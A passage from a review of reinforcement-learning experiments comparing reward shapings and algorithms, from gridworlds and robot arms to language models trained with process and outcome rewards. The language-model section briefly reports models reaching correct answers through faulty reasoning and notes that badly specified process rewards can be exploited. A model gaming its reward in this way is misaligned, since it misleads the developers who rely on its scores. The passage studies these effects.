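The formulations also differed in when an episode ends, which could explain much of minimum-time training's advantage. An agent that reaches the target in 50 steps can practise 20 approaches in the time a guiding-reward agent takes to finish one 1,000-step episode. The guiding and contact rewards use the same episode length, so they allow a fairer comparison between dense and sparse rewards. When Vasan and colleagues scored both on the contact reward, the contact policies did as well as the guiding policies or slightly better. The gap between either group and the minimum-time policies was much larger, which suggests that the termination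 rule mattered more than how dense the reward was.

The advantage was also smaller on real hardware. Vasan and colleagues trained two robot arms to reach targets using camera images. The minimum-time policies were only slightly faster than the guiding-reward policies and stayed on target somewhat longer.

Vasan and colleagues also counted how often an untrained policy reached the target in 20,000 steps, and found that this predicted whether training with the minimum-time reward would succeed. They adjusted the time limit, aiming for at least ten hits. For one of the real arms, a limit of 3 seconds gave about 13 hits and 30 seconds gave about 8, perhaps because an arm stuck in an unhelpful position stays there until the next reset. A comparison between sparse and dense rewards can therefore depend on the time limit, which isn't part of either reward.

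### Tasks where both rewards end level

A sparse reward may only slow learning if chance successes are common enough. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, show this mathematically for an agent that learns to reach a target. When the target is small and movement is barely penalized, learning time grows exponentially with the square of the initial error, but the agent still learns to reach the target. If the movement penalty is noticeable, their equations imply that an agent far from the target could settle on hardly moving.

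The crystal-aligning agents in *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* fit the first case, since those trained with sparse and dense rewards ended up performing equally well. The dense reward has no formal guarantee, but agents can't gain reward by moving in loops. It divides the reward for progress by the square root of the step number, so an agent that moves away and comes back loses more on the way out than it regains on the way back.

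The comparison covered only cubic crystals, which were the easiest to align because they have several equivalent target orientations. Less symmetrical crystals took more steps, and a sparse reward might have done worse on them. The researchers mapped thousands of routes taken by agents trained on the dense reward and found that the routes often followed particular lines of symmetry. Mapping routes for the sparse reward in the same way would make it possible to compare how the two sets of agents behave.

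Shuhailo, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Shaping in Planning*, compared eight rewards on planning problems, such as stacking blocks or scheduling deliveries. They kept PPO, the network and the hyperparameters fixed, and trained agents with each reward three times across nine kinds of problem. Agents trained with the sparse reward, which is given at the end for the number of subgoals achieved, solved 40.4% of problems. Those trained with a potential-based reward solved 41.6%, and those rewarded for each new subgoal solved 39.5%.

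Under the last of these, an agent gains 1 for each subgoal it achieves and loses 1 for each it undoes, so its undiscounted total is the final number of achieved subgoals minus the initial number. Without discounting, this dense reward therefore ranks all plans the same way as the sparse reward, and PPO did about equally well with both.

Another reward ranked plans as the researchers wanted, by subgoals first and length second. It adds δ/(t + 2) − δ/(t + 1) at step t, where δ is smaller than the value of one subgoal. Over a plan of n steps, these terms add up to δ/(n + 1) − δ, so a shorter plan scores higher, but never by enough to outweigh a subgoal. This reward solved 38.9% of problems, slightly fewer than the sparse reward, which is the same for long and short plans that reach the same subgoals unless rewards are discounted.

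Shuhailo and colleagues conclude that the choice of shaping has a limited effect with PPO in this setting, which is fair for the best rewards but not for all of them. Agents trained with a reward for improving on the best state so far solved 32.6% of problems, and those trained with a reward for relative improvement solved 28.1%. On transport problems, each of these groups solved about 30%, compared with 71% for agents trained with the sparse reward. Each search had only 30 seconds, and training lasted only ten passes through the problems, so a low score may reflect slow learning rather than a worse converged policy.

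The potential-based reward did change the plans. On planetary rover problems, it led to the highest success rate of any reward, 61%, but the plans were often much longer than those from the reward for each new subgoal. Someone who needed short plans might well prefer the subgoal reward, despite its lower success rate.

Dense rewards can also help early in training and hurt later. *AtomicRL* (2026) compares dense rewards for continuous progress with sparser rewards for completed subtasks, on long tasks for a robot arm. With SAPO, one of its two training algorithms, the subtask rewards led to a higher success rate. The paper attributes this to dense rewards helping while success is rare but later distracting the agent from finishing the task. It therefore gradually reduces the weight of the dense reward during training.

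### When getting closer leads to a dead end

In *Keeping Your Distance*, Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019) ran experiments in which a distance reward trapped agents in local optima without changing the global optimum. The reward was 1 if the agent reached the goal and otherwise the negative of its distance from the goal at the end of the episode.

One experiment trained PPO five times with a distance-shaped reward on a maze where the agent has to move away from the goal before it can reach it. In every run, the agent learned to go to the end of a corridor near the goal and never got further. A simulated four-legged robot got stuck in much the same way behind the wall of a U-shaped maze. PPO also failed to solve these tasks with the plain sparse reward, but distance shaping consistently led it to a particular wrong policy.

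Local optima can also occur in tasks without walls. In another task, the agent moves around a 13 × 13 grid and switches pixels on or off to copy a pattern. The distance is the number of wrong pixels, so the agent never has to make the picture worse to finish it. But early in training, when its actions are nearly random, switching a pixel on usually makes the picture worse. PPO quickly learned to stop switching pixels and made no further progress. Agents that had to build structures in Minecraft similarly stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 episodes.

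Trott and colleagues' solution, Sibling Rivalry, runs the policy twice from the same start with the same goal. A run that reaches the goal still earns 1. Otherwise, its reward is the distance from its end point to the other run's end point minus the distance from its end point to the goal, capped at 0.

Suppose the first run ends in a dead end 3 metres from the goal. If the second run ends there too, its reward is 0 − 3 = −3. If it ends 5 metres from the goal and 4 metres from the dead end, its reward is 4 − 5 = −1. The ordinary distance reward would be −3 at the dead end and −5 at the second location, so Sibling Rivalry reverses which one gets the higher reward and encourages the agent to explore elsewhere.

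PPO with Sibling Rivalry found the goal in all five runs of both mazes and also learned the pixel task. This shows that the failures didn't come from a limit on what PPO's networks could represent. But the method also changes which episodes PPO learns from. It drops the episode in each pair that ended closer to the goal, unless that episode succeeded or the two ended close together. The experiments therefore don't show how much the new reward would achieve by itself.

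In a similar example from drone racing, *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025) reports that a reward for progress towards the next gate discouraged a drone from flying around obstacles, because the detour first took it away from the gate. The same reward worked well on tracks without obstacles. Drones trained with a sparse reward sometimes had the same success rate on those tracks, but they flew more slowly.

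### Do agents with different shaping behave differently?

Cooperative games may reveal differences in behaviour, since two agents with incompatible habits will get in each other's way. Powell, Yu and Tokekar (2026), in *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings*, studied this in Overcooked, a game where two players prepare and deliver meals. All agents had the same sparse objective, but their shaped rewards gave different weights to six things, such as picking up a dish or being near a pot.

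The researchers paired their agents with unfamiliar partners that had trained on randomly chosen shaping weights. In one kitchen, an agent from a standard training method scored 20.6. When ten such agents with the same shaping voted on each action, they scored 67.4. Ten agents that also voted but had trained with different shaping weights scored between 85.6 and 131.4, depending on how the researchers chose the weights.

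These results are consistent with shaping having changed the agents' behaviour, but they don't establish it. The partners differed from the tested agents in training algorithm and random seed as well as shaping. Voting alone tripled the score without any variety in the rewards. Some of the new weights may also have produced better players, not just different ones. One selection method chose weights predicted to score well, and it did very well in all three kitchens even though its weights varied the least. Powell and colleagues measured how much the weights varied, but not how much the agents' actions did.

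A more direct test would use one algorithm throughout. Each agent would play with partners trained with the same shaping but a different seed, and then with partners trained with different shaping. If all the agents did well with their own training partners but worse with differently shaped partners than with partners that shared their shaping, shaping would be the likely cause of the gap.

These experiments give the strongest evidence for effects on learning speed, which appear in the lava, arm-reaching and crystal-alignment tasks. Differences in final score often come from runs that never found the goal, and some of those runs might have found it with more training. The evidence on behaviour is the weakest. The humanoid's posture and the length of the rover plans suggest that shaping can change what an agent does without changing its score much, but neither experiment compared those differences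 with the variation among runs trained on the same reward.

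## Experiments that combine several rewards with several algorithms

An experiment with one algorithm can't show how another algorithm would respond to the same rewards. If shaping raises PPO's score by 20 points, it might raise SAC's by 2, or lower it. To find out, researchers have to train every algorithm with every reward, which is called a crossed design. The number of runs grows quickly, and ten rewards, four algorithms and ten seeds already require 400.

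### Thousands of rewards for one gridworld

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a large experiment of this kind in a small gridworld called Hungry Thirsty. Food is in one corner and water in another, with walls in between, and an episode lasts 200 steps. The agent can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty, and eating keeps hunger away for one step. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and then it has to return to the water. The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry.

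Each reward function is a list of four numbers, which are the rewards the agent receives when it is hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither, respectively. The sparse reward function is [0, 0, 1, 1], which gives the agent 1 for every step without hunger. A shaped reward function such as [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] also rewards the agent for not being thirsty.

The researchers built rewards from nine values between −1 and 1 and removed the rewards that obviously favour drinking forever. They trained Q-learning agents with the remaining 5,196, using different discount factors and learning rates. Because deep networks take longer to train, the researchers compared PPO, A2C, DDQN and Q-learning on only 107 rewards, which experts had written during a study of reward design. They trained ten agents for each combination and summed the task metric over all of training.

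Booth and colleagues call a reward overfit if it beats some alternative in the learning contexts where it was tested but does worse than that alternative on average across a wider range of contexts. If this is common, many comparisons between algorithms are unfair. Suppose a researcher tunes a reward for an algorithm, then removes one component of the algorithm and sees the score fall. The component may be useful, or the score may have fallen because the reward was tuned for the full algorithm.

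### Do different learners rank rewards the same way?

To see how common this is, the researchers ranked the rewards by score in each setting and compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, τ. Ignoring ties, τ is the share of all pairs of rewards that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

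| Settings compared | Number of rewards | τ |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, γ = 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Q-learning, γ = 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Q-learning, γ = 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Q-learning, learning rates 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |
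| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |

Even the highest value, 0.25 for PPO and A2C, means that the two algorithms agree on only about 62% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Booth and colleagues conclude that a reward's performance depends heavily on the learner.

That may be right, but noise also lowers τ. Two algorithms that responded identically to every reward would still produce different rankings if ten runs gave only a rough estimate of each score. Training the same algorithm twice with different seeds and correlating the two rankings would measure this effect. Without that check, we can't tell whether 0.25 is low or close to the highest value possible with such noisy scores.

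The scores seem noisy. With the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], DDQN scored 232,055 and A2C scored 107. The researchers chose this reward for a follow-up because the gap was so large, and trained 30 new agents with each algorithm. Based on the midpoints of the published intervals, the new averages were about 139,000 for DDQN and 15,000 for A2C. The difference was still statistically significant but shrank by almost half, as one would expect after choosing an extreme case.

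The correlation also gives equal weight to good and bad rewards, but a designer mostly cares about the good ones. Seven of the nine best rewards for PPO are also among the nine best for A2C. Three rewards are in the top nine for all three algorithms (PPO, A2C and DDQN), whereas independent rankings would have fewer than 0.1 in common on average. So the algorithms' best rewards overlapped much more than the near-zero correlations suggest.

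One of those three rewards is [−0.5, −0.5, 10, 10], which is the sparse reward multiplied by 10.5 with 0.5 subtracted at every step. Since every episode has the same length, these changes don't affect the optimal policy. Agents trained on it scored about 300,000 with Q-learning and only 60,000 with A2C, one of the largest gaps between the two algorithms. But 60,000 was one of A2C's best results, so the gap mainly shows that A2C did badly in general.

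For both PPO and A2C, the sparse reward produced the highest accumulated score of all 107 rewards, including the shaped ones that the experts tried.

### The best reward for each setting

Booth and colleagues also took the three best rewards from each Q-learning setting and trained 1,000 new agents with each. The winner at γ = 0.99 and a learning rate of 0.05 was [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], which is again the sparse reward rescaled, with a constant subtracted. For each of the other settings, the table compares this reward's average with that of the reward that won the original search there.

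| Change to the standard setting | Rescaled sparse reward | Original winner in that setting |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.8 | 107,000 | 88,000 |
| γ = 0.5 | 101,000 | 99,000 |
| Learning rate 0.25 | 54,000 | 77,000 |

At γ = 0.8 the rescaled sparse reward clearly outperformed the reward that had ranked first, and at γ = 0.5 the two performed equally well. With 5,196 candidates and only ten runs each, the top-ranked reward usually owes some of its rank to luck. A designer who used the rescaled sparse reward at all three discount factors would have done at least as well as with the top-ranked rewards.

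At a learning rate of 0.25, the reward [−0.1, −0.1, 1, 0.05] beat the rescaled sparse reward by 23,000 in accumulated score, but at 0.05 it lost by about 11,000. With 1,000 runs for each combination of settings, this is good evidence that which reward is better depends on the learning rate, at least by this measure.

### Why the same reward works in one setting and fails in another

In some of these cases, changing the discount factor changed the optimal policy. The reward [−0.05, −0.1, 1, 0.5] averaged about 99,000 at γ = 0.99 and 10,000 at γ = 0.5. The agent receives −0.05 per step when it is hungry and thirsty but −0.1 when it is only hungry, so drinking lowers its reward until it reaches the food. At γ = 0.5, an agent that never drinks has a return of −0.05/(1 − 0.5) = −0.1. If it drinks and walks to food three steps away, the shortest distance in either grid size used in the study, its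 return is about −0.12 at best. With this reward and discount factor, even an agent that learned perfectly would therefore starve.

Slow learning probably explains why the reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] scored about 94,000 at γ = 0.8 but 13,000 at γ = 0.99, although eating is worthwhile at both. An agent that never eats has a return of −1/(1 − γ), which is −5 at γ = 0.8 and −100 at γ = 0.99. If the table of values starts at zero, Q-learning has to lower its estimates much further at γ = 0.99 before it stops preferring actions it has rarely tried. More training might well close the gap in scores.

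A2C may have failed with [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] because it got stuck in a local optimum. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns up to 0.2 per step. If the food is five steps away, going back and forth between food and water earns about 0.4 per step, but the agent has to give up its steady reward to discover this. If the food is 16 steps away, as in the worst layout, the agent usually gets thirsty on the way and going back and forth earns only about 0.13 per step, so staying at the water is the better policy under this reward. The researchers had checked the 107 rewards for correctness only on the easier layouts, so some low scores may come from learners that correctly optimised a bad reward.

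### What the accumulated score shows about the final policy

The accumulated score, like the average success rate in Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grid experiments, mixes learning speed with the quality of the final policy. Very low scores are more informative. A2C's score of 107 works out to one step without hunger every 47 episodes, while DDQN averaged 46 such steps per episode. An agent that did as well as DDQN would have reached 107 within three episodes, so A2C can't have learned a good policy before the last few episodes of those first runs. We don't know whether it would have learned one with more training.

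The length of training can change which algorithm looks best, according to work discussed in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025). It is better to measure speed and final performance separately, as *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) does. The paper tests Q-learning and two related algorithms, SARSA and Expected SARSA, with 18 combinations of learning rate and exploration rate. For each reward, it records the final return and the area under the learning curve. It then averages each measure over all the agents, which helps identify rewards that work in many settings but hides any disagreement between algorithms.

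### How much depends on the hyperparameters

Booth and colleagues used one set of hyperparameters per algorithm for all 107 rewards, although some rewards gave at most 1 per step and others gave up to 100. As with SAC, a larger reward makes a fixed entropy bonus less important, and it can make a fixed learning rate too high. Tuning an algorithm may therefore remove an apparent mismatch between it and a reward.

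In *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (2024), Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues trained PPO and SAC to make a simulated humanoid walk as far as possible. They used an automated search to tune the weights in the reward, the hyperparameters, or both, and scored the trained policies on the task, not on the reward used in training.

| What the search tuned | PPO | SAC |
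|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4,196 | 3,273 |
| Reward weights | 4,464 | 5,284 |
| Hyperparameters | 4,826 | 4,881 |
| Both | 5,433 | 6,033 |

PPO was well ahead of SAC with the default settings, but tuning the reward put SAC ahead. SAC also caught up when the search kept the default reward and tuned only the hyperparameters, so much of its disadvantage came from its default hyperparameters rather than from a default reward that suits only PPO.

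After hyperparameter tuning, reward tuning still improved SAC's score by about 1,150 points, compared with about 600 for PPO. However, the search found separate rewards for each algorithm, and neither algorithm was trained with the other's reward, so the results don't show that the two needed different rewards.

Dierkes and colleagues also varied reward weights and hyperparameters together for PPO in a task where a probe must land on the moon. The best weight for the distance to the landing pad changed a lot with the hyperparameters, while the best weight for tilting hardly changed.

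### Two dense rewards for robot arms

Meta-World is a set of 50 simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a drawer or picking up an object. Its maintainers later replaced the original dense rewards with new ones, and researchers kept comparing results across the two versions. In *Meta-World+* (2025), McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues trained several algorithms with both versions, using ten seeds each, and measured success rates.

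The older rewards differ in scale between tasks, and the one for picking up and placing an object ranges from slightly below zero to about 1,200 per step. The newer rewards stay between 0 and 10. The table gives success rates in per cent for three algorithms, Soft Modularization (SM), PaCo and MOORE. All three learn many tasks at once, but they differ in how they share a network between tasks.

| Algorithm | 10 tasks, older reward | 10 tasks, newer reward | 50 tasks, older reward | 50 tasks, newer reward |
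|---|---|---|---|---|
| SM | 71.4 | 84.9 | 60.6 | 65.8 |
| PaCo | 26.2 | 73.6 | 18.6 | 58.4 |
| MOORE | 61.4 | 83.2 | 61.2 | 65.3 |

On ten tasks, the newer reward raised PaCo's success rate by 47 points and SM's by 14. All three algorithms did better with the newer reward, but the size of the gain depended on the algorithm. Their ranking on ten tasks was the same with both rewards. On 50 tasks, only SM and MOORE changed places, and they were less than one point apart with either reward.

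However, comparing scores from different versions of the reward can reverse a ranking. SM beat PaCo when both used the same reward, but PaCo with the newer reward scored higher than SM with the older one. An earlier paper listed SM at 71.8 and PaCo at 85.4, and McLean and colleagues include these figures among results that researchers often compare incorrectly.

MAML and RL², two algorithms that learn to adapt quickly to new tasks, were affected differently by the choice of reward. MAML did about equally well with both rewards, while RL² did much worse with the older one. Reward scale probably explains these results. The algorithms in the table use SAC-style critics, which fit large and uneven values poorly. MAML and RL² estimate values with a simple linear fit that is less sensitive to scale, but RL² also feeds the raw reward into its policy network. If so, the effect depends on how each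 algorithm's code handles large numbers, and rescaling the older rewards might remove much of it.

These results concern success rates late in training, so they are more direct evidence about final policies than the accumulated scores from Hungry Thirsty. But both rewards are dense, so the results don't show whether the effect of shaping a sparse reward would also differ between algorithms.

### Swapping rewards between two humanoid learners

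In *FastTD3*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) swapped two rewards between two algorithms and looked at the resulting behaviour. FastTD3 is a version of TD3 that collects data from many simulations at once and learns from very large batches. They trained it to make a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid walk, using a reward that others had probably tuned for PPO. The gait was poor, so they tuned the reward for FastTD3 by strengthening its penalties, then trained PPO with the new reward as well.

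| Reward | PPO | FastTD3 |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned for PPO | Natural walking gait | Abrupt arm movements, not fit for a real robot |
| Tuned for FastTD3 | Slow training and a gait that is too slow | Smooth gait |

Each reward worked with the algorithm it was tuned for and failed with the other. If the gaits are typical, at least one algorithm must have stopped short of the optimum under each reward, unless two very different gaits happen to be equally good. Unlike in the Meta-World results, the reversal here is complete and concerns how the trained robots behave.

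The measurement is much weaker, though, because Seo and colleagues judged the gaits by eye and didn't report a measure of smoothness, walking speed or distance between policies. They didn't say how many times they ran the swap. Their learning curves for other experiments use three runs, and humanoid gaits can differ a lot between seeds. PPO was slow to train with the FastTD3 reward, so it might have walked faster after more training.

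The researchers reasonably conclude that episode return may not capture how useful a policy is. A robot that swings its arms abruptly can still follow speed commands well and earn a high return. A crossed experiment that records only returns could therefore miss the kind of difference that made these policies unusable.

### One simpler reward for several algorithms

A few months later, many of the same researchers used almost the same reward for several algorithms. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) note that rewards for walking humanoids often have more than 20 terms, but they used fewer than ten, including terms for following speed commands, lifting the feet, staying upright and avoiding jerky actions. They report that these terms were enough for FastTD3, PPO and FastSAC, a similarly sped-up version of SAC, on two humanoid robots.

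One simple reward did work for both FastSAC and FastTD3, although the researchers aimed only for a "nearly identical" reward across algorithms and robots. So an algorithm like FastTD3 doesn't always need its own reward. A reward with many finely balanced terms may be more likely to suit only the algorithm it was tuned on.

But this second humanoid study doesn't test that idea, because the researchers also changed many other things. They reduced FastTD3's maximum exploration noise from 0.4 to 0.05, normalised the activity inside the networks, and trained on mirrored data to encourage a symmetrical gait. Any of these changes could have made the arm movements smoother, and the researchers didn't train the new versions with the old, longer reward for comparison.

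PPO learned more slowly and struggled when the simulation pushed the robot every one to three seconds. The learning curves plot how well the robots followed speed commands against training time, so they mainly compare how fast the algorithms learn. The algorithms had the same reward terms, but the penalties grew as episodes got longer, so an algorithm that learned to keep the robot upright sooner also faced the full penalties sooner.

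### Learned shaping with SAC and PPO

*Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards* (Holmes and Chi, 2025) compares shaped and delayed rewards under both SAC and PPO. With the delayed reward, an agent receives the episode's total reward only at the end. The paper's method, ARES, learns a shaped reward by training a transformer on recorded episodes to predict each episode's total reward. The shaped reward for a step is the transformer's output when the other steps are hidden from the final prediction. The shaped reward is not guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy.

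The experiments used five simulated robots, with ten runs per condition, and the agents were scored on the original reward. The table shows which reward did better when ARES had learned only from random actions.

| Task | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | Shaped | Delayed |
| Swimmer | Delayed | About equal |
| HalfCheetah | About equal | About equal |
| Hopper | Shaped | Shaped |
| Inverted double pendulum | Shaped | Shaped |

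Only Walker2d, a two-legged robot, shows a full reversal, with shaping helping SAC and hurting PPO. On Swimmer, shaping hurt SAC and made little difference to PPO. When ARES learned from a SAC agent's training data instead, shaping worked very well for SAC on Swimmer but did little for PPO. Holmes and Chi suggest that this is because SAC does badly on Swimmer and PPO does well, so SAC's data contains little that could improve PPO. Shaping would then have done little for PPO because of the data behind the reward rather than how PPO learns.

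The Walker2d result is harder to interpret because SAC used a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and PPO used γ = 0.999. If a walker earns r per step but receives the total only when it falls, falling after t steps gives it rt, and taking one more step first gives it r(t + 1), discounted by γ. Another step increases the discounted reward only while t is below γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 steps for SAC and 999 for PPO. With the delayed reward, the SAC agent therefore does best by falling after about 100 steps, while the PPO agent does best by walking almost to the 1,000-step limit. The agent can't observe the step count, so it couldn't follow this rule exactly, but it still has an incentive to fall early.

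Shaping may therefore have helped SAC on Walker2d because the delayed reward was a worse match for the task at SAC's discount factor. Training both algorithms at both discount factors would test this. The agents with delayed rewards improved little on most tasks after a million steps, so the comparison is mostly between agents at a fixed point in training, not converged policies.

### Would the differences survive more training?

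Longer training should close the gaps that come from slow learning. It won't help when the reward and the discount factor make starving or falling optimal, and it may not help an agent stuck in a local optimum.

None of these experiments trained every combination of reward and algorithm to convergence with hyperparameters tuned for each. They give strong evidence that the effect of a reward after a fixed amount of training depends on the algorithm and its settings. They give much weaker evidence that converged policies also depend on the combination of reward and algorithm. The humanoid swap is the most direct example, but it needs repeated runs and a measure of gait to be strong evidence.

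## Experiments on language models

Developers use reinforcement learning to train language models, especially for mathematics and programming. The model is the policy, the prompt and the text so far are the state, and each action is the choice of the next token (a word or part of a word). An outcome reward, such as 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, is very sparse because a solution may be thousands of tokens long. A process reward scores intermediate steps, and it acts as shaping when developers add it to an outcome reward. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), outcome rewards are easy to collect but don't show which step caused a failure. Process rewards give denser feedback, but they are harder to collect and easier to exploit if badly specified.

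### Process rewards and the invariance theorem

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats process rewards as potential-based shaping and uses partial credit, such as the fraction of valid steps, as the potential. This is guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged only if the model receives the change in partial credit at each step and the finished answer has a potential of zero. Rewarding each good step directly has no such guarantee. If each valid step earns 0.1 and a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer with 20 valid steps earns 2.0, more than the 1.5 earned by a correct answer with five valid steps.

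Potential-based shaping can have no effect in two algorithms that are common for language models. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) subtracts the average reward of the other answers and doesn't divide. Without discounting, and with the potential set to zero at the end of each answer, the shaping terms over an answer add up to minus the potential of the question, which is the same for every answer in the group. If the algorithm gives each answer a single score, subtracting the average removes the shaping. Shaping can then affect training only if the algorithm credits individual steps or the designer gives up the guarantee that shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

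Small rewards that differ between answers can have a large effect in GRPO. Suppose all eight answers to a question are correct, but four earn an extra 0.01 for style. GRPO divides each reward's difference from the mean by the standard deviation, which is 0.005 here, so the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if four answers had been right and four wrong. With RLOO, they are about +0.006 and −0.006. The same style bonus could therefore change a model's writing a lot under GRPO and very little under RLOO.

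### Correct answers with faulty reasoning

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, tested whether models with similar scores reason equally well. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. For each version of the model, human raters checked the reasoning in 200 correct answers and counted how many contained a wrong step.

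One version of the model learned only from final answers, by generating many solutions to each problem and training on those that reached the right answer. Another learned to imitate solutions written by people. Their final-answer error rates were close, at 23.5% and 22.3%, but 19.8% of the first version's correct answers contained faulty reasoning, such as "there are 2 days in a day", compared with 11.4% for the second.

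Two models with nearly the same score reasoned differently, but they were also trained with different algorithms, one by reinforcement learning and the other by imitation. The raters also often disagreed. The first model's rate of faulty reasoning was 7.9% if both raters had to find a mistake and 31.7% if only one did, while the second's was 4.8% and 18.0%.

Uesato and colleagues also continued training the imitation-trained model by reinforcement learning with three different signals: whether the final answer was correct, a reward model that predicts whether a solution will reach the right answer, and a reward model that predicts whether the steps so far are correct. The first two columns below give error rates when a reward model helped choose among 96 solutions, and the last gives the error rate when the language model always took the most probable token.

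| Training signal | Wrong final answer, 96 solutions | Faulty reasoning, 96 solutions | Wrong final answer, one solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 14.2% | 3.7% | 35.0% |
| Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% | 31.2% |
| Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% | 34.4% |

The two reward models led to almost the same results with 96 solutions, but those results also depend on how well the reward model chooses among them. With one solution each, the trained policies were 3.2 points apart.

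This comparison doesn't isolate the type of feedback either. The process reward model started from the weights of the outcome reward model, and it selected solutions one step at a time instead of as a whole. The outcome reward model had also more or less learned to check steps, since its predictions agreed with human judgements of the steps 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77%. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where faulty steps rarely lead to a correct answer.

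### Accuracy and coherence under GRPO

In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) varied the reward and kept the algorithm fixed. They used GRPO to train a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on GSM8K for 580 training steps with an outcome reward, a process reward or a mixture of the two. The process reward was the fraction of steps in an answer that matched a reference solution, with a penalty for answers that were much too long. They measured accuracy on 1,319 questions and the other quantities on only 45.

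| Reward | Accuracy | Coherent reasoning | Deviation from reference length, in steps | Steps matching the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 40% | 3.6 | 77% |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 60% | 3.5 | 84% |
| Process only | 63.7% | 22% | 6.5 | 64% |

The process reward made the model more accurate, but its answers were longer and less often coherent. These results contradict the paper's abstract, which describes the model's reasoning as more valid and closer to the reference length. When the outcome reward had 10% of the weight, the model lost 2.6 points of accuracy but reasoned coherently almost three times as often. When the outcome reward had 90% of the weight, accuracy was 49.3%, lower than with the outcome reward alone.

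Oddly, the model trained only on the fraction of matching steps had the lowest fraction of matching steps. Vasan and colleagues' method of scoring policies on each other's rewards can help interpret this result. If the outcome-trained model really does better on the process reward, then GRPO did not find the best policy for that reward. But 45 questions are too few to be sure, and Palandye and colleagues report only one result per reward.

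Scoring a model on its shaped reward can also make training look more successful than it was. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes an agent for office work trained with penalties for faults such as repeated calls to the same tool. Its score after penalties rose from 58.9% to 80.2%, while its task score rose from 69.3% to 80.3%, so about half of the apparent improvement came from avoiding penalties.

### One extra reward in four algorithms

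Few experiments on language models test every combination of reward and algorithm, but Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Structural Conformance of Reasoning using Process Mining*, added the same reward to four algorithms. A stronger model first solves each problem. Another model then labels every step in that solution and in the learner's with one of 20 activities, such as "Apply Theorem" or "Check Validity". The extra reward, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the learner's sequence of activities matches the stronger model's. The learner receives it as one number for the whole answer, in addition to the usual reward for correctness.

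The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for 240 steps with PPO, RLOO, GRPO and GSPO. GSPO is similar to GRPO but limits how much the probability of a whole answer can change, rather than the probability of each token. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests. Before this training, the model averaged 19.4%.

| Algorithm | Without the extra reward | With the extra reward | Relative change |
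|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 22.3% | 20.8% | −6.5% |
| RLOO | 20.4% | 21.6% | +6.1% |
| GRPO | 19.9% | 22.5% | +12.7% |
| GSPO | 17.2% | 30.7% | +79% |

Lee and colleagues report an average of 32.5% and a gain of 89% for GSPO with the extra reward, but that average covers seven tests, while the averages for the other trained models cover five.

The changes in PPO's and RLOO's average scores with the extra reward depend on a handful of questions. PPO's average fell because of a Korean university entrance exam, where its score dropped from 36.7% to 23.3%, or from 11 correct answers to 7 if the exam has 30 questions. Without that exam, its average would have risen from 18.7% to 20.2%. RLOO's average rose because its score on a competition exam went from 0% to 10%, and without that exam its average would have fallen slightly. The paper reports no repeated runs. GSPO's gain is much larger, but part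 of it only brings GSPO back to the level of the untrained model, because GSPO without the extra reward did worse than that model.

Lee and colleagues attribute GSPO's gain to the algorithm and the reward both treating an answer as a single unit. But RLOO also gives each answer one advantage and updates the probability of the answer as a whole, and it gained little. Dividing by the standard deviation might explain why GRPO and GSPO benefited more than RLOO, but not why GSPO benefited so much more than GRPO.

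The paper describes 240 steps as early optimisation, not convergence. Its main benchmark comparison after 3,000 steps includes only GSPO with the extra reward, alongside models that other researchers had trained. The crossed experiment is therefore evidence that the algorithms responded differently at first, but they might have ended up with similar policies.

Changing the extra reward also changed how the model wrote. Its answers became longer when the researchers used GSPO to train it only to avoid missing activities, but shorter and more random in their choice of tokens when they trained it only to avoid unnecessary activities. The two versions differed clearly in length and randomness but fairly little in their average scores on the five tests, which were 24.3% and 26.7%. Randomness is only a rough measure of diversity because a model can word the same solution in many ways.

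### Rewards unrelated to correctness

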